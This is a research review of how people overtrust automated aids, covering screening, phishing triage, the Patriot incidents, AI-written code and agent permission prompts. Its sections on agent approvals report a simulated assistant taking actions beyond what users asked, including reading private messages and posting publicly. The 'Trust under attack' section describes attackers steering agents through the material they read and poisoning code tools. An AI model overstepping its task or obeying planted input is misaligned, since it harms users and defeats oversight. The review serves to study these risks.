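Catch rates seem to fall as the aid improves, but the evidence is mixed. In the second experiment, people caught significantly fewer false alarms when the aid was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* that a further experiment replicated this decline. They appear to mean the third experiment above, in which Matzen and colleagues found that the decline was not statistically significant.

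Fewer targets can get through even when the catch rate is lower. In the second experiment, the aid that was 70% right missed 12 Ts, and the average person overlooked about four of them. The aid that was 90% right missed four, and the average person overlooked about two of those.

Participants also estimated how accurate their aid had been. Of the 208, 42 overestimated its accuracy and 98 underestimated it. Among people whose aid was 50% accurate, those who overestimated it answered correctly for 67% of the images with errors, compared with 85% for those who judged it correctly. Overtrust may have made them search less carefully. But people who overlook an aid's errors will naturally think it more accurate, so the mistakes may have caused the overestimates.

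The mix of error types also affected how often people caught them. With an aid that was 90% right, people caught 89% of the false alarms when these made up two-thirds of its errors, but only 50% when they made up one-third. Regularly catching an obvious error may keep people alert. People also caught more of the misses when false alarms were the more common error (44% against 26%), but this difference could have been due to chance.

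People caught more of the Ts that the aid missed when the researchers told them that the images without a T mattered most, apparently because they searched the unmarked images to make sure. With the least accurate aid, they caught 51% of these Ts, compared with 28% for people told to classify every image correctly. Specifically warning people that the aid might miss a T had no clear effect.

In these experiments, the aid's errors were rare but targets were common, since at least 60% of the images contained a T. The participants also had little reason to care about the answers. A safeguards inspector would care more, but would see far fewer targets.

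### Classified documents

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports a Sandia experiment that gave specialists a text task closer to their own work. The specialists were derivative classifiers, who compare documents with an official guide to decide whether they contain classified information. Their most serious mistake is to pass a classified document as unclassified.

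Fourteen classifiers read 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system, 16 of them classified. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Some suggestions supposedly came from a machine-learning system, which also listed and highlighted key terms. Others came from a system that applied rules from the classification guide.

When the machine-learning system wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified", the experts' accuracy was 25% lower in relative terms than with no suggestion (the researchers withheld the actual figures as sensitive). The rule-based system's wrong "unclassified" labels, which came without highlighting or rules, did not significantly reduce accuracy. Stites and colleagues conclude that the extra information made the wrong suggestion more persuasive.

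That explanation is plausible, but the two systems differed in other ways, and each expert saw only about four classified excerpts wrongly labelled "unclassified", divided between the systems. If it is right, it is troubling, because the researchers had kept the highlighting from the correct version, so the experts were accepting "unclassified" even with the relevant terms marked.

The opposite error mainly slowed experts down. When a system wrongly labelled an unclassified excerpt "classified", experts who gave the right answer took longer than they did without a suggestion.

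In a second experiment, seven experts read full documents of up to 113 pages and could click through an interactive version of the guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they took by 42%. Wrong suggestions had an estimated effect of a 14% improvement in accuracy, but the confidence interval ran from an 85% loss to a 113% gain, so the result does not rule out a large loss. The experts were also more confident when they wrongly agreed with an "unclassified" suggestion than when they rightly rejected one, so asking them how confident they were would not have identified the dangerous cases.

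### When most alarms are false

Because people find misses so hard to catch, Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to make safeguards aids more sensitive, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. They also had people search photographs for the cooling towers of power stations, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. Its errors made novices less accurate than they were with no aid, while a small group of nuclear experts did no worse. The experts could easily reject a box around a smokestack, but a novice might not be able to tell a smokestack from a cooling tower.

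The advice is sound if people keep taking the alarms seriously. Suppose the designers make the invented aid more sensitive, so that it flags 98 of the 100 targets instead of 95, but also 5% of the harmless items instead of 2%. Only 1 flag in 52 would then be real. If the screener acted on 90% of the real flags before the change, they caught 85.5 targets on average. They will catch more with the new setting only if they act on more than about 87% of the real flags.

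Research on baggage screening suggests that the loss can be much larger than that. Some airports use software that draws a red frame around anything in a bag that might be explosive. In most countries, a framed bag automatically goes for a second search. In others, the screener looks at the frame and decides whether the bag needs one. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of the second arrangement with 122 professional screeners and three simulated aids. The figures below come from *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre that ran the experiment.

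| Explosives the aid flagged | Harmless bags it flagged | Alarms that were real | Alarms screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed the alarms about as often as the alarms were right. This is a poor policy even if it reflects well-calibrated beliefs about the alarms, because a screener who thinks there is a 30% chance that a bag contains explosives should send every such bag for a search, not three in ten.

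The screeners followed real alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random. They also cleared most of the first decision aid's many false alarms, which would otherwise have slowed the queue. But bare explosives have no wires or detonator and can look like harmless organic material, and with that aid the screeners dismissed about half of the real alarms for them, so they detected fewer than the aid would have alone. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore real alarms after many false ones.

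The effect could be worse at an airport. The percentages in the table imply that 8% or 9% of the bags in the experiment contained explosives. According to CASRA, simulated explosives appear in only 1% to 2% of the images at a real checkpoint. At 1%, only about 1 in 24 of the first decision aid's alarms would be right. CASRA therefore recommends that airports instruct screeners to send every flagged bag for a second search, or have the machine do it automatically, when fewer than half of the alarms are real.

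### Alarms in the wrong place

An alarm can also do harm after the screener has correctly dismissed it. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied miscues, in which an explosives detection aid frames a harmless object in a bag that has a gun or a knife elsewhere. They tested 112 airport screeners and analysed the results of 99, who each inspected 534 images. About a quarter of the images contained a prohibited item.

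Every screener's aid flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. The wrong alarms were all on harmless bags for one group, all miscues for another, and half of each for a third. The knife detection rate was about 8 percentage points lower in the groups with miscues. The results for guns, which are easier to recognise, were less consistent.

The aid looked only for explosives, so it gave no information about knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead people to stop searching. That would explain the result in the group with only miscues, where half of the 32 knife images had one. If the whole drop in detection came from those images, screeners' detection rate for those knives fell by about 16 percentage points. In the mixed group, only eight knife images had a miscue, so the same explanation would require a drop of about 32 points. The unpredictable mixture may have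 made the screeners worse at searching in general.

Overtrust does not explain the result well. The screeners rated their trust in the aid at about 3 out of 7, with no significant difference between the groups, and they usually recognised wrong alarms. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence against complacency, adding that people are unlikely to become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are right. But they measured whether screeners accepted the alarms, not how thoroughly they searched the rest of the bag, and a screener who is sceptical of an alarm can still search too little outside the frame.

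### Security operations centres

In a security operations centre, analysts monitor an organisation's computer systems and decide which alerts need investigating. They receive many alerts, have little time for each, and increasingly use AI to sort them.

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) watched people use a simulated AI tool of this kind. The alerts included clear attacks, harmless events and misleading cases, and the tool's advice was sometimes wrong. Some participants accepted more and more of its recommendations, made decisions faster and began to describe them as "obvious". Others encountered an early error and remained sceptical, checking by hand and often overriding the tool even after its advice improved. Participants also accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones.

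The study is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring an effect. It doesn't report the number of participants or any statistical tests, and not all participants were professional analysts. It also compares people who encountered an early error with people who did not, although everyone supposedly saw the same alerts in the same order. Perhaps the groups differed in whether they noticed the error, in which case the sceptics may have been more careful from the start.

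Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) provides much stronger evidence. Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing, attempts to trick them into giving away information or access. The experiment randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, each sorting 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. A second group had the same order but did not know about the agent. The third had no agent and a random order.

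The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. Each queue included one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious", both with plausible reasons taken from other emails.

| | With the agent's verdicts | No agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the malicious email that the agent had cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly judged the harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
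| Correctly cleared other harmless emails | 86% | 65% |

The agent's false reassurance nearly tripled the rate at which analysts overlooked a malicious email. Its false alarms had no significant effect. Analysts using the agent spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the group without it, so they were evidently not accepting the alarms without thought.

It is hard to attribute the missed emails to overtrust alone. Bono had told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which was exactly the proportion in their queue, so analysts who believed this trusted the verdicts to the right degree. The order of the emails may also have contributed. The malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared was in a run of 20 that were otherwise harmless, so the analysts were looking for a rare target, while those without an agent found malicious emails scattered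 throughout. Including the group that saw the same order without verdicts could have separated these explanations, but Bono's main comparison of errors leaves that group out.

Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. But they still caught 54% of its planted misses, and with no review they would catch none. The time a review takes shows what those catches would cost. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes.)

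At the rate in the collection, about 118 of 1,000 reported emails would be malicious. If the agent found 80% of these, as Bono assumes in the less favourable calculations, it would clear 882 emails, including about 24 malicious ones. Reading all 882 at 1.8 minutes each would take an analyst 26 hours and catch about 13 of the 24, or one every two hours. The recommendation is therefore sensible if overlooking a malicious email does less harm, on average, than losing about two hours of an analyst's time. For an organisation that expects serious attacks, the harm may be much greater. The real misses could also be harder to spot than the planted ones, especially if an attacker wrote them to get past the agent.

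Reviewing more alerts can also lower detection. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates that when analysts have time to review all of a system's alerts rather than 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because the calculation assumes that analysts are right 90% of the time, so they dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they review. The calculation involved no human participants, and analysts may dismiss a larger share if they respond to false alarms as the baggage screeners did.

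### The Patriot incidents

A screener who is unsure about a bag can have it searched, but the crews of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003 had no similar way to check their targets. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what appeared to be a missile heading for them.

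The inquiry found several causes besides the crew's acceptance of the classification. The system's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's signal with a code for a friendly aircraft, had probably failed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had a limited view of what else was in the air. Their training had also concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

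A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised the identification equipment and the poor exchange of information between units. It also found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software, which suggests that they learned to overtrust it from their training.

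Real targets were also rare, with nine ballistic missile attacks against about 41,000 allied flights in the task force's figures. If a system recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would issue about four false missile warnings, nearly a third of the total.

Knowing the system's exact error rate would not have given the Patriot crew a way to check whether the system had classified the Tornado correctly. They would still have had a minute to decide whether to fire at something that might be a missile or a friendly aircraft.

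## Software security: AI-written code, approval requests and proofs

A programmer who gets code from an AI assistant is in a better position than the Patriot crews, because all the evidence is on the screen and there is usually time to read it. But the obvious check is to run the code, which shows whether it works but little about whether it is safe.

### Why working code can be unsafe

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended. Suppose a school wants a function that adds new students to a database, and an AI assistant writes one that pastes the student's name into a database command. The programmer tries a few names, and each student appears in the table. But somebody could enter a "name" that contains part of a command, and the database would carry it out. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the commands.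 Testing with ordinary names won't reveal the flaw, because the function handles them correctly.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes a benchmark, BaxBench, in which AI models wrote the server side of web applications. About half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack.

Many vulnerabilities are also omissions. A program that connects to a server should confirm that it has reached the right one, but a program without that step connects just as well. The reviewer must notice that the step is missing, with no suspicious line to look at. People in the Sandia experiments had a similar problem when the aid left a T unmarked.

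Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that AI systems now produce code, tests and summaries faster than ordinary review can absorb them. Suppose that code contains one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, and that a reviewer can read 1,500 lines a day and find 60% of the vulnerabilities in them. If the team writes 1,500 lines a day, an average of 0.6 vulnerabilities a day go undetected. If AI agents raise output to 6,000 lines and the reviewer still reads 1,500, the average rises to 5.1. Four times as much code leads to more than eight times as many undetected vulnerabilities, even though the quality of the code and the reviewer's care haven't changed.

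### Writing code with an assistant

An early experiment suggested that AI assistants led programmers to write less secure code and to be more confident that it was secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. They randomly gave 33 of them access to an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Compared with the other 14, this group wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, but on average rated their answers as more secure on all five.

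The evidence about security is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On a task about signing messages, 3% of people with the assistant (one of 33) wrote a secure answer, against 21% of those without it (three of 14). Most of that gap came from answers that didn't run or that the researchers couldn't classify. On the database task, according to the text, 36% of people with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, against 7% of those without it. In the results table, the second figure is 21%. If the table is right, the difference is small enough to be chance. Across all the tasks, the effect of the assistant fell just short of statistical significance.

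On a task about restricting access to files, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant's security at 4.0 on average, while those with secure answers rated it at 1.5. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have trusted the assistant less because they had caught it making a mistake. One participant with an insecure answer wrote tests for the code and submitted it once it passed. The tests covered whether the code worked, but the flaw was in the security of a library the assistant had chosen.

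Later experiments have not generally found that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build a small web application with user accounts. Among the applications that worked, the average security score out of five was 2.07 for developers using the free version of Google's Gemini, 2.26 for those using the paid version and 1.81 for those using no AI. The differences favoured Gemini but weren't statistically significant. About 40% of the applications written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with fewer than 20% of those written with it. But roughly 95% of applications in every group lacked protection against forged requests, a common attack in which another website acts in the user's name. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

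In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The harder task was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got it working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in an average of 62 minutes without Copilot. Copilot had no significant effect on security, and no program on either task met all of the researchers' security requirements.

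The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Yet when asked after each task whether they had solved it securely, they disagreed only 11 times out of 88. Eight of those answers came from developers working without Copilot and three from developers using it, a difference that could be chance. Much of the overconfidence therefore can't be overtrust in the assistant, since people were also overconfident about code they had written themselves. Copilot may still increase the harm, because a program that doesn't run never reaches users, and on the Gmail task Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that ran. (On the easier task, every program ran with or without it.)

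### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

These experiments mostly scored finished programs, so they don't show how often people read flawed AI-written code and noticed the flaw. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) provides more direct evidence from 14 observed coding sessions. Only two developers found security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were other security concerns. The other 12 developers either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. This is evidence that people skip security review, but 14 sessions are too few to estimate reliably how often they do.

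Developers may read AI-written code as carefully as other code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. They did not seem to read them more closely, judging by how far their eyes jumped between stops. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't record who found them. Extra time on a passage is weak evidence of a better review, because the students in Manzey's study opened the right readings and still missed the contradiction.

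*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) also does not test whether reviewers can detect faulty patches. Its participants, mostly Master's students, chose between two working patches for each vulnerability.

Data from real projects are concerning but inconclusive. Developers usually propose a change through a pull request, which colleagues review before merging. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that projects merged pull requests co-written by AI faster than purely human ones, with fewer comments and reviews. Reviewers may have been careless, or the changes may have been simpler. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 from AI agents. Even these introduced recurring weaknesses, including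 injection flaws, though reviewers may have caught them before merging.

### Acceptance is not trust

Many studies of programmers measure how much AI-written code people accept, rather than whether they detect errors in it, and call the result trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, reviewed this literature and found that it rarely defines trust. Like Lee and See, they point out that behaviour also depends on factors such as time pressure, and they add that many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. A high acceptance rate also can't show whether trust was appropriate, so a company that tries to "increase trust" by this measure may be increasing overtrust.

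Perry and colleagues used copying as a stand-in for trust in their experiment. On the C task, nobody copied the assistant's code directly, partly because the assistant kept answering in other languages. The zero copying rate on that task therefore reflects the assistant's output more than participants' attitudes to it.

### Requests for permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask the user to approve a step before taking it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent asked by default before running a command or changing a file. The post describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

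The requests often give users little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. It looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reading the request twice wouldn't help, because the user would have to open the script. The paper also examined 290 reports of incidents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without asking, and in 31 the request had been uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

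People who keep getting harmless requests learn to approve them without reading, because reading them never seems to achieve anything. Suppose one request in 2,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. A user who reads them all spends over five and a half hours for each dangerous one. By the checking rule, reading them all is a waste of time if the worst outcome is an hour restoring files from a backup, but well worth it if the agent can delete a company's customer records. Someone who learns to click through requests when only backed-up files are at risk may do the same when customer records are.

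Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, since an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. Plans are easier to read than commands, but users may also reject more of them because they contain more to disagree with.

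Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits the idea that repetition reduces attention, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. More than four in five testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, so fatigue during the session can't be the main reason they approved it. They may already have had a habit of approving requests, or not understood the command. They were also working in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest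 in finding that people perform badly.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the request shows what it will do, but a request to run a setup script may not show that the script deletes files.

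Asking less often may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later.

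| Action beyond the task | Approved when asked about every action | Approved when asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

People who had set rules saw about 11 requests instead of 18 but approved a larger share of the ones they should have questioned. Part of the gap comes from selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for an action wasn't asked about it. But selection can't explain all of it, because even counting automatic refusals, this group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the other group. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They felt about as much in control as everyone else.

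The experiment supports only limited conclusions, partly because Yan later recruited some of the people who set rules, without random assignment. Some approvals of unrequested actions were also probably not mistakes, since a person might welcome an action they didn't request, such as a call to confirm a flight.

### Trust under attack

An attacker can choose which errors occur. A program that fails on one input in a million is very reliable for ordinary users, but an attacker who knows that input can make it fail every time. The same applies to an AI system's summaries. Dykstra points out that anyone who can influence the material an agent reads may be able to steer its interpretation, and that attackers can target the evidence people rely on as well as the software.

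Suppose an AI assistant writes 10,000 summaries, and attackers have shaped the source material for ten of them. Only two of those ten are right, compared with 99% of the rest. Overall reliability is still about 98.9%, so a user who estimates it at 99% is almost perfectly calibrated on average. For the ten attacked summaries, however, that estimate is 79 percentage points too high.

The user can't see which ten summaries were attacked, so calling each one a separate case of overtrust would be hindsight. But the user can often see where the material came from. If 500 of the summaries draw on text that outsiders could have written, and these include all ten attacks, that group's error rate is about 2.6% rather than 1%, which may be enough to make checking worthwhile. The loss is also likely to be larger, because an attacker has no reason to cause a harmless mistake.

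Past experience is a poor guide here because an attacker can wait until people have stopped checking after a long clean record, so the bound of roughly 3/*n* no longer holds. Dykstra notes that attackers may also exploit approval fatigue or time their actions for when people are overloaded.

Attackers can also make a check look independent when it isn't. If one agent changes some code, writes the tests and summarises the result, a reviewer who compares the code, tests and summary is still relying on a single source. Something that misleads the agent about the code may also mislead it about the tests.

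Baltes and colleagues describe a philosophical distinction between justified and well-grounded trust that applies here. A person who trusts a system because of good performance reports has justified trust, even if the reports were forged. But in that case the trust isn't well grounded, because the system doesn't deserve it. The person's estimate of the system fits the evidence but is too high. Telling the user to follow the evidence more closely would make matters worse, because the attacker has changed the evidence.

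Few experiments have tested how people respond to a tool that an attacker has corrupted. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) reports one with 30 professional developers, divided equally between a code-completion tool, a tool that generated code on request and no tool. According to Jost and colleagues, developers were more likely to write insecure code if they used a poisoned tool, which attackers had influenced to suggest such code. No group used an unpoisoned tool, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the poisoning. It does suggest that professional experience is not enough to filter out bad suggestions.

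### What a proof leaves to the reader

Software can do some of the checking, but people may then overtrust the software that checks. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. A widely used security scanner reported none of them. A programmer who took its silence as a sign of safety would have been wrong every time. When the researchers gave 89 of the pieces back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. (All 89 were vulnerable, so this doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms about safe code.)

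Mousavi and colleagues also asked Copilot to review developers' code for security. It corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code could have used an outdated security protocol. But it never flagged several protections that were missing from the Gmail programs.

A proof gives a much stronger guarantee. The programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to trust the author of the proof or read thousands of steps. But the proof only shows that the program meets the specification, so somebody still has to judge whether the specification expresses what people wanted.

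Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. They write this specification:

For any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

In words, no number may come before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this apparent definition of sorting, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be out of order. The proof is short and correct, and the checker accepts it.

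The specification requires sorted output but forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Obvious repairs can fail too:

| Added requirement | A useless program that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is as long as the input | Turns [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in the output appears in the input | Returns an empty list |
| The input and output contain the same numbers, ignoring repeats | Turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] |

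The specification must require each number to appear in the output exactly as many times as in the input. Even then, it leaves out how long the program may take. The proof may also assume something false about the computer, such as that it can store whole numbers of any size. As Dykstra puts it, a proof is evidence within a model and a set of assumptions.

A proof checker therefore leaves people with much less to read, but they can still overtrust the specification, which they have to read themselves. Suppose one specification in 20 omits something important, and readers notice half of these omissions. Then 2.5% of the "verified" programs don't do what people wanted, however reliable the checker is. If readers skip the specification because the program is labelled "verified", the figure doubles to 5%.

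Sorting takes two lines to specify, and most people can tell what a sorted list should look like. The specification for a payment system may run to many pages, and an AI may have written it along with the program and the proof. The mistake may be a missing requirement, which is as hard to notice as a missing security step in code. Even after a proof, trying the program on a few examples can help. The empty-list program passes the proof checker, but running it once on [3, 1, 2] would reveal the error.

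## What makes people check again

A programmer with a finished proof may still skip a one-line test that would expose a mistake in the specification. How to change this depends on why people skip checks. Of the three invoice clerks, the one who overrated the aid needs to learn its true error rate, the one who found checking tedious needs an easier check, and the one who would have repaired only part of the damage needs a bigger stake in the result. An employer can also reorganise the work so that checks happen whether or not the clerks would choose to make them.

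Any of these remedies can appear to work just by making people suspicious, if a researcher counts only the wrong outputs they accept. Suppose that people accept 95% of an aid's right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones, and that after a lecture on the aid's failings they accept 85% and 50%. Over 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of them wrong, they accept ten fewer wrong answers but reject 90 more right ones, so they make 80 more mistakes than before. They are also no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 35 percentage points.

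Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, explain why reducing trust may not be enough to prevent overtrust. Trust makes people willing to rely on a system, so increasing it can prevent disuse. But to avoid overtrust, people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a particular output, and trusting the system less doesn't necessarily give them that ability. Peters and Visser cite evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale. If so, someone could use an aid readily and still look out for signs of a wrong answer.

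Remedies that lead people to check outputs are safer in this respect than those that lead people to reject them, because someone who checks a correct output will usually accept it and lose only time.

### Seeing the aid fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people monitor an aid better after seeing it fail in training. The researchers used the simulated life-support system that Manzey's team also used in the 2012 experiments, and analysed results from 23 engineering students. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for some students, but failed to report two of ten faults for the others.

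The students then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid reported the first nine faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group also looked at more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute rather than 14.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group overlooked it, so the difference had almost gone. The warned students seem to have learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. The advantage of the training was that the others learned it when a missed fault did no harm.

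The effect was also narrow. At the end of the session, the aid reported a fault but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, at nearly the same rate in both groups. Both groups had been opening only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the opposite pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

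This means trainers may have to stage every important kind of failure. It also suggests that the students lowered their trust in the function that had failed, rather than becoming suspicious of the whole aid. Lee and See would call this functional specificity.

Telling people about failures works less well than showing them the failures. In Skitka's experiment on one- and two-person crews, participants who were told that they could verify the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31. A third group, also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

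Skitka reports that the group that learned about the errors did significantly better than both of the others. The difference between 3.31 and 2.59 looks less reliable than this suggests, because scores varied widely within each group. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, possibly because people are reminded of their training when the aid gives a directive but not when it fails to announce an event.

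Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but this had no effect on either kind of error. A label that appears on every directive doesn't help people tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and they can easily learn to ignore it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Even the best-instructed students in Skitka's experiment followed more than two wrong directives out of six.

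### Stated limitations and confidence scores

A warning is more useful if it specifies which outputs to doubt. "This system makes mistakes" applies equally to every result from the pharmacist's tablet identifier, but "this system is wrong about one small white tablet in five" would have given the pharmacist a reason to look up the code.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of introducing people to an AI system that classifies skin lesions. The 418 UK participants each rated 15 of the system's predictions. Each prediction came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the result.

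One group saw no examples beforehand. Others saw high-confidence predictions from the AI, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Only this last introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance.

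Participants' calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew which predictions were right. The set of images people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Participants only rated the predictions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have acted on fewer wrong ones.

A confidence score can direct attention in the same way, one output at a time. Jovchevski and colleagues list the lack of such feedback among the conditions that tend to increase automation bias. Suppose the invoice aid marks 100 of every 1,000 invoices as doubtful, and that 11 of those 100 and nine of the other 900 are wrong. The error rate among the unmarked invoices is 1%, below the 1.43% at which a check becomes worthwhile, so the clerk should check only the marked ones.

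| | Check all 1,000 invoices | Check the 100 marked invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 5,000 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Errors found | 14 | 7.7 |
| Repair work avoided | 7,000 minutes | 3,850 minutes |
| Net saving | 2,000 minutes | 3,350 minutes |
| Catch rate | 70% | 39% |

The confidence score saves the clerk more time overall but almost halves the catch rate. A manager who judged the score by the catch rate alone would remove it. If an uncaught error did much more harm, the clerk should keep checking everything.

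All this depends on the score being lower when the aid is wrong, and on the display not discouraging checking. One display in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did discourage it.

### Evidence that is quick to check

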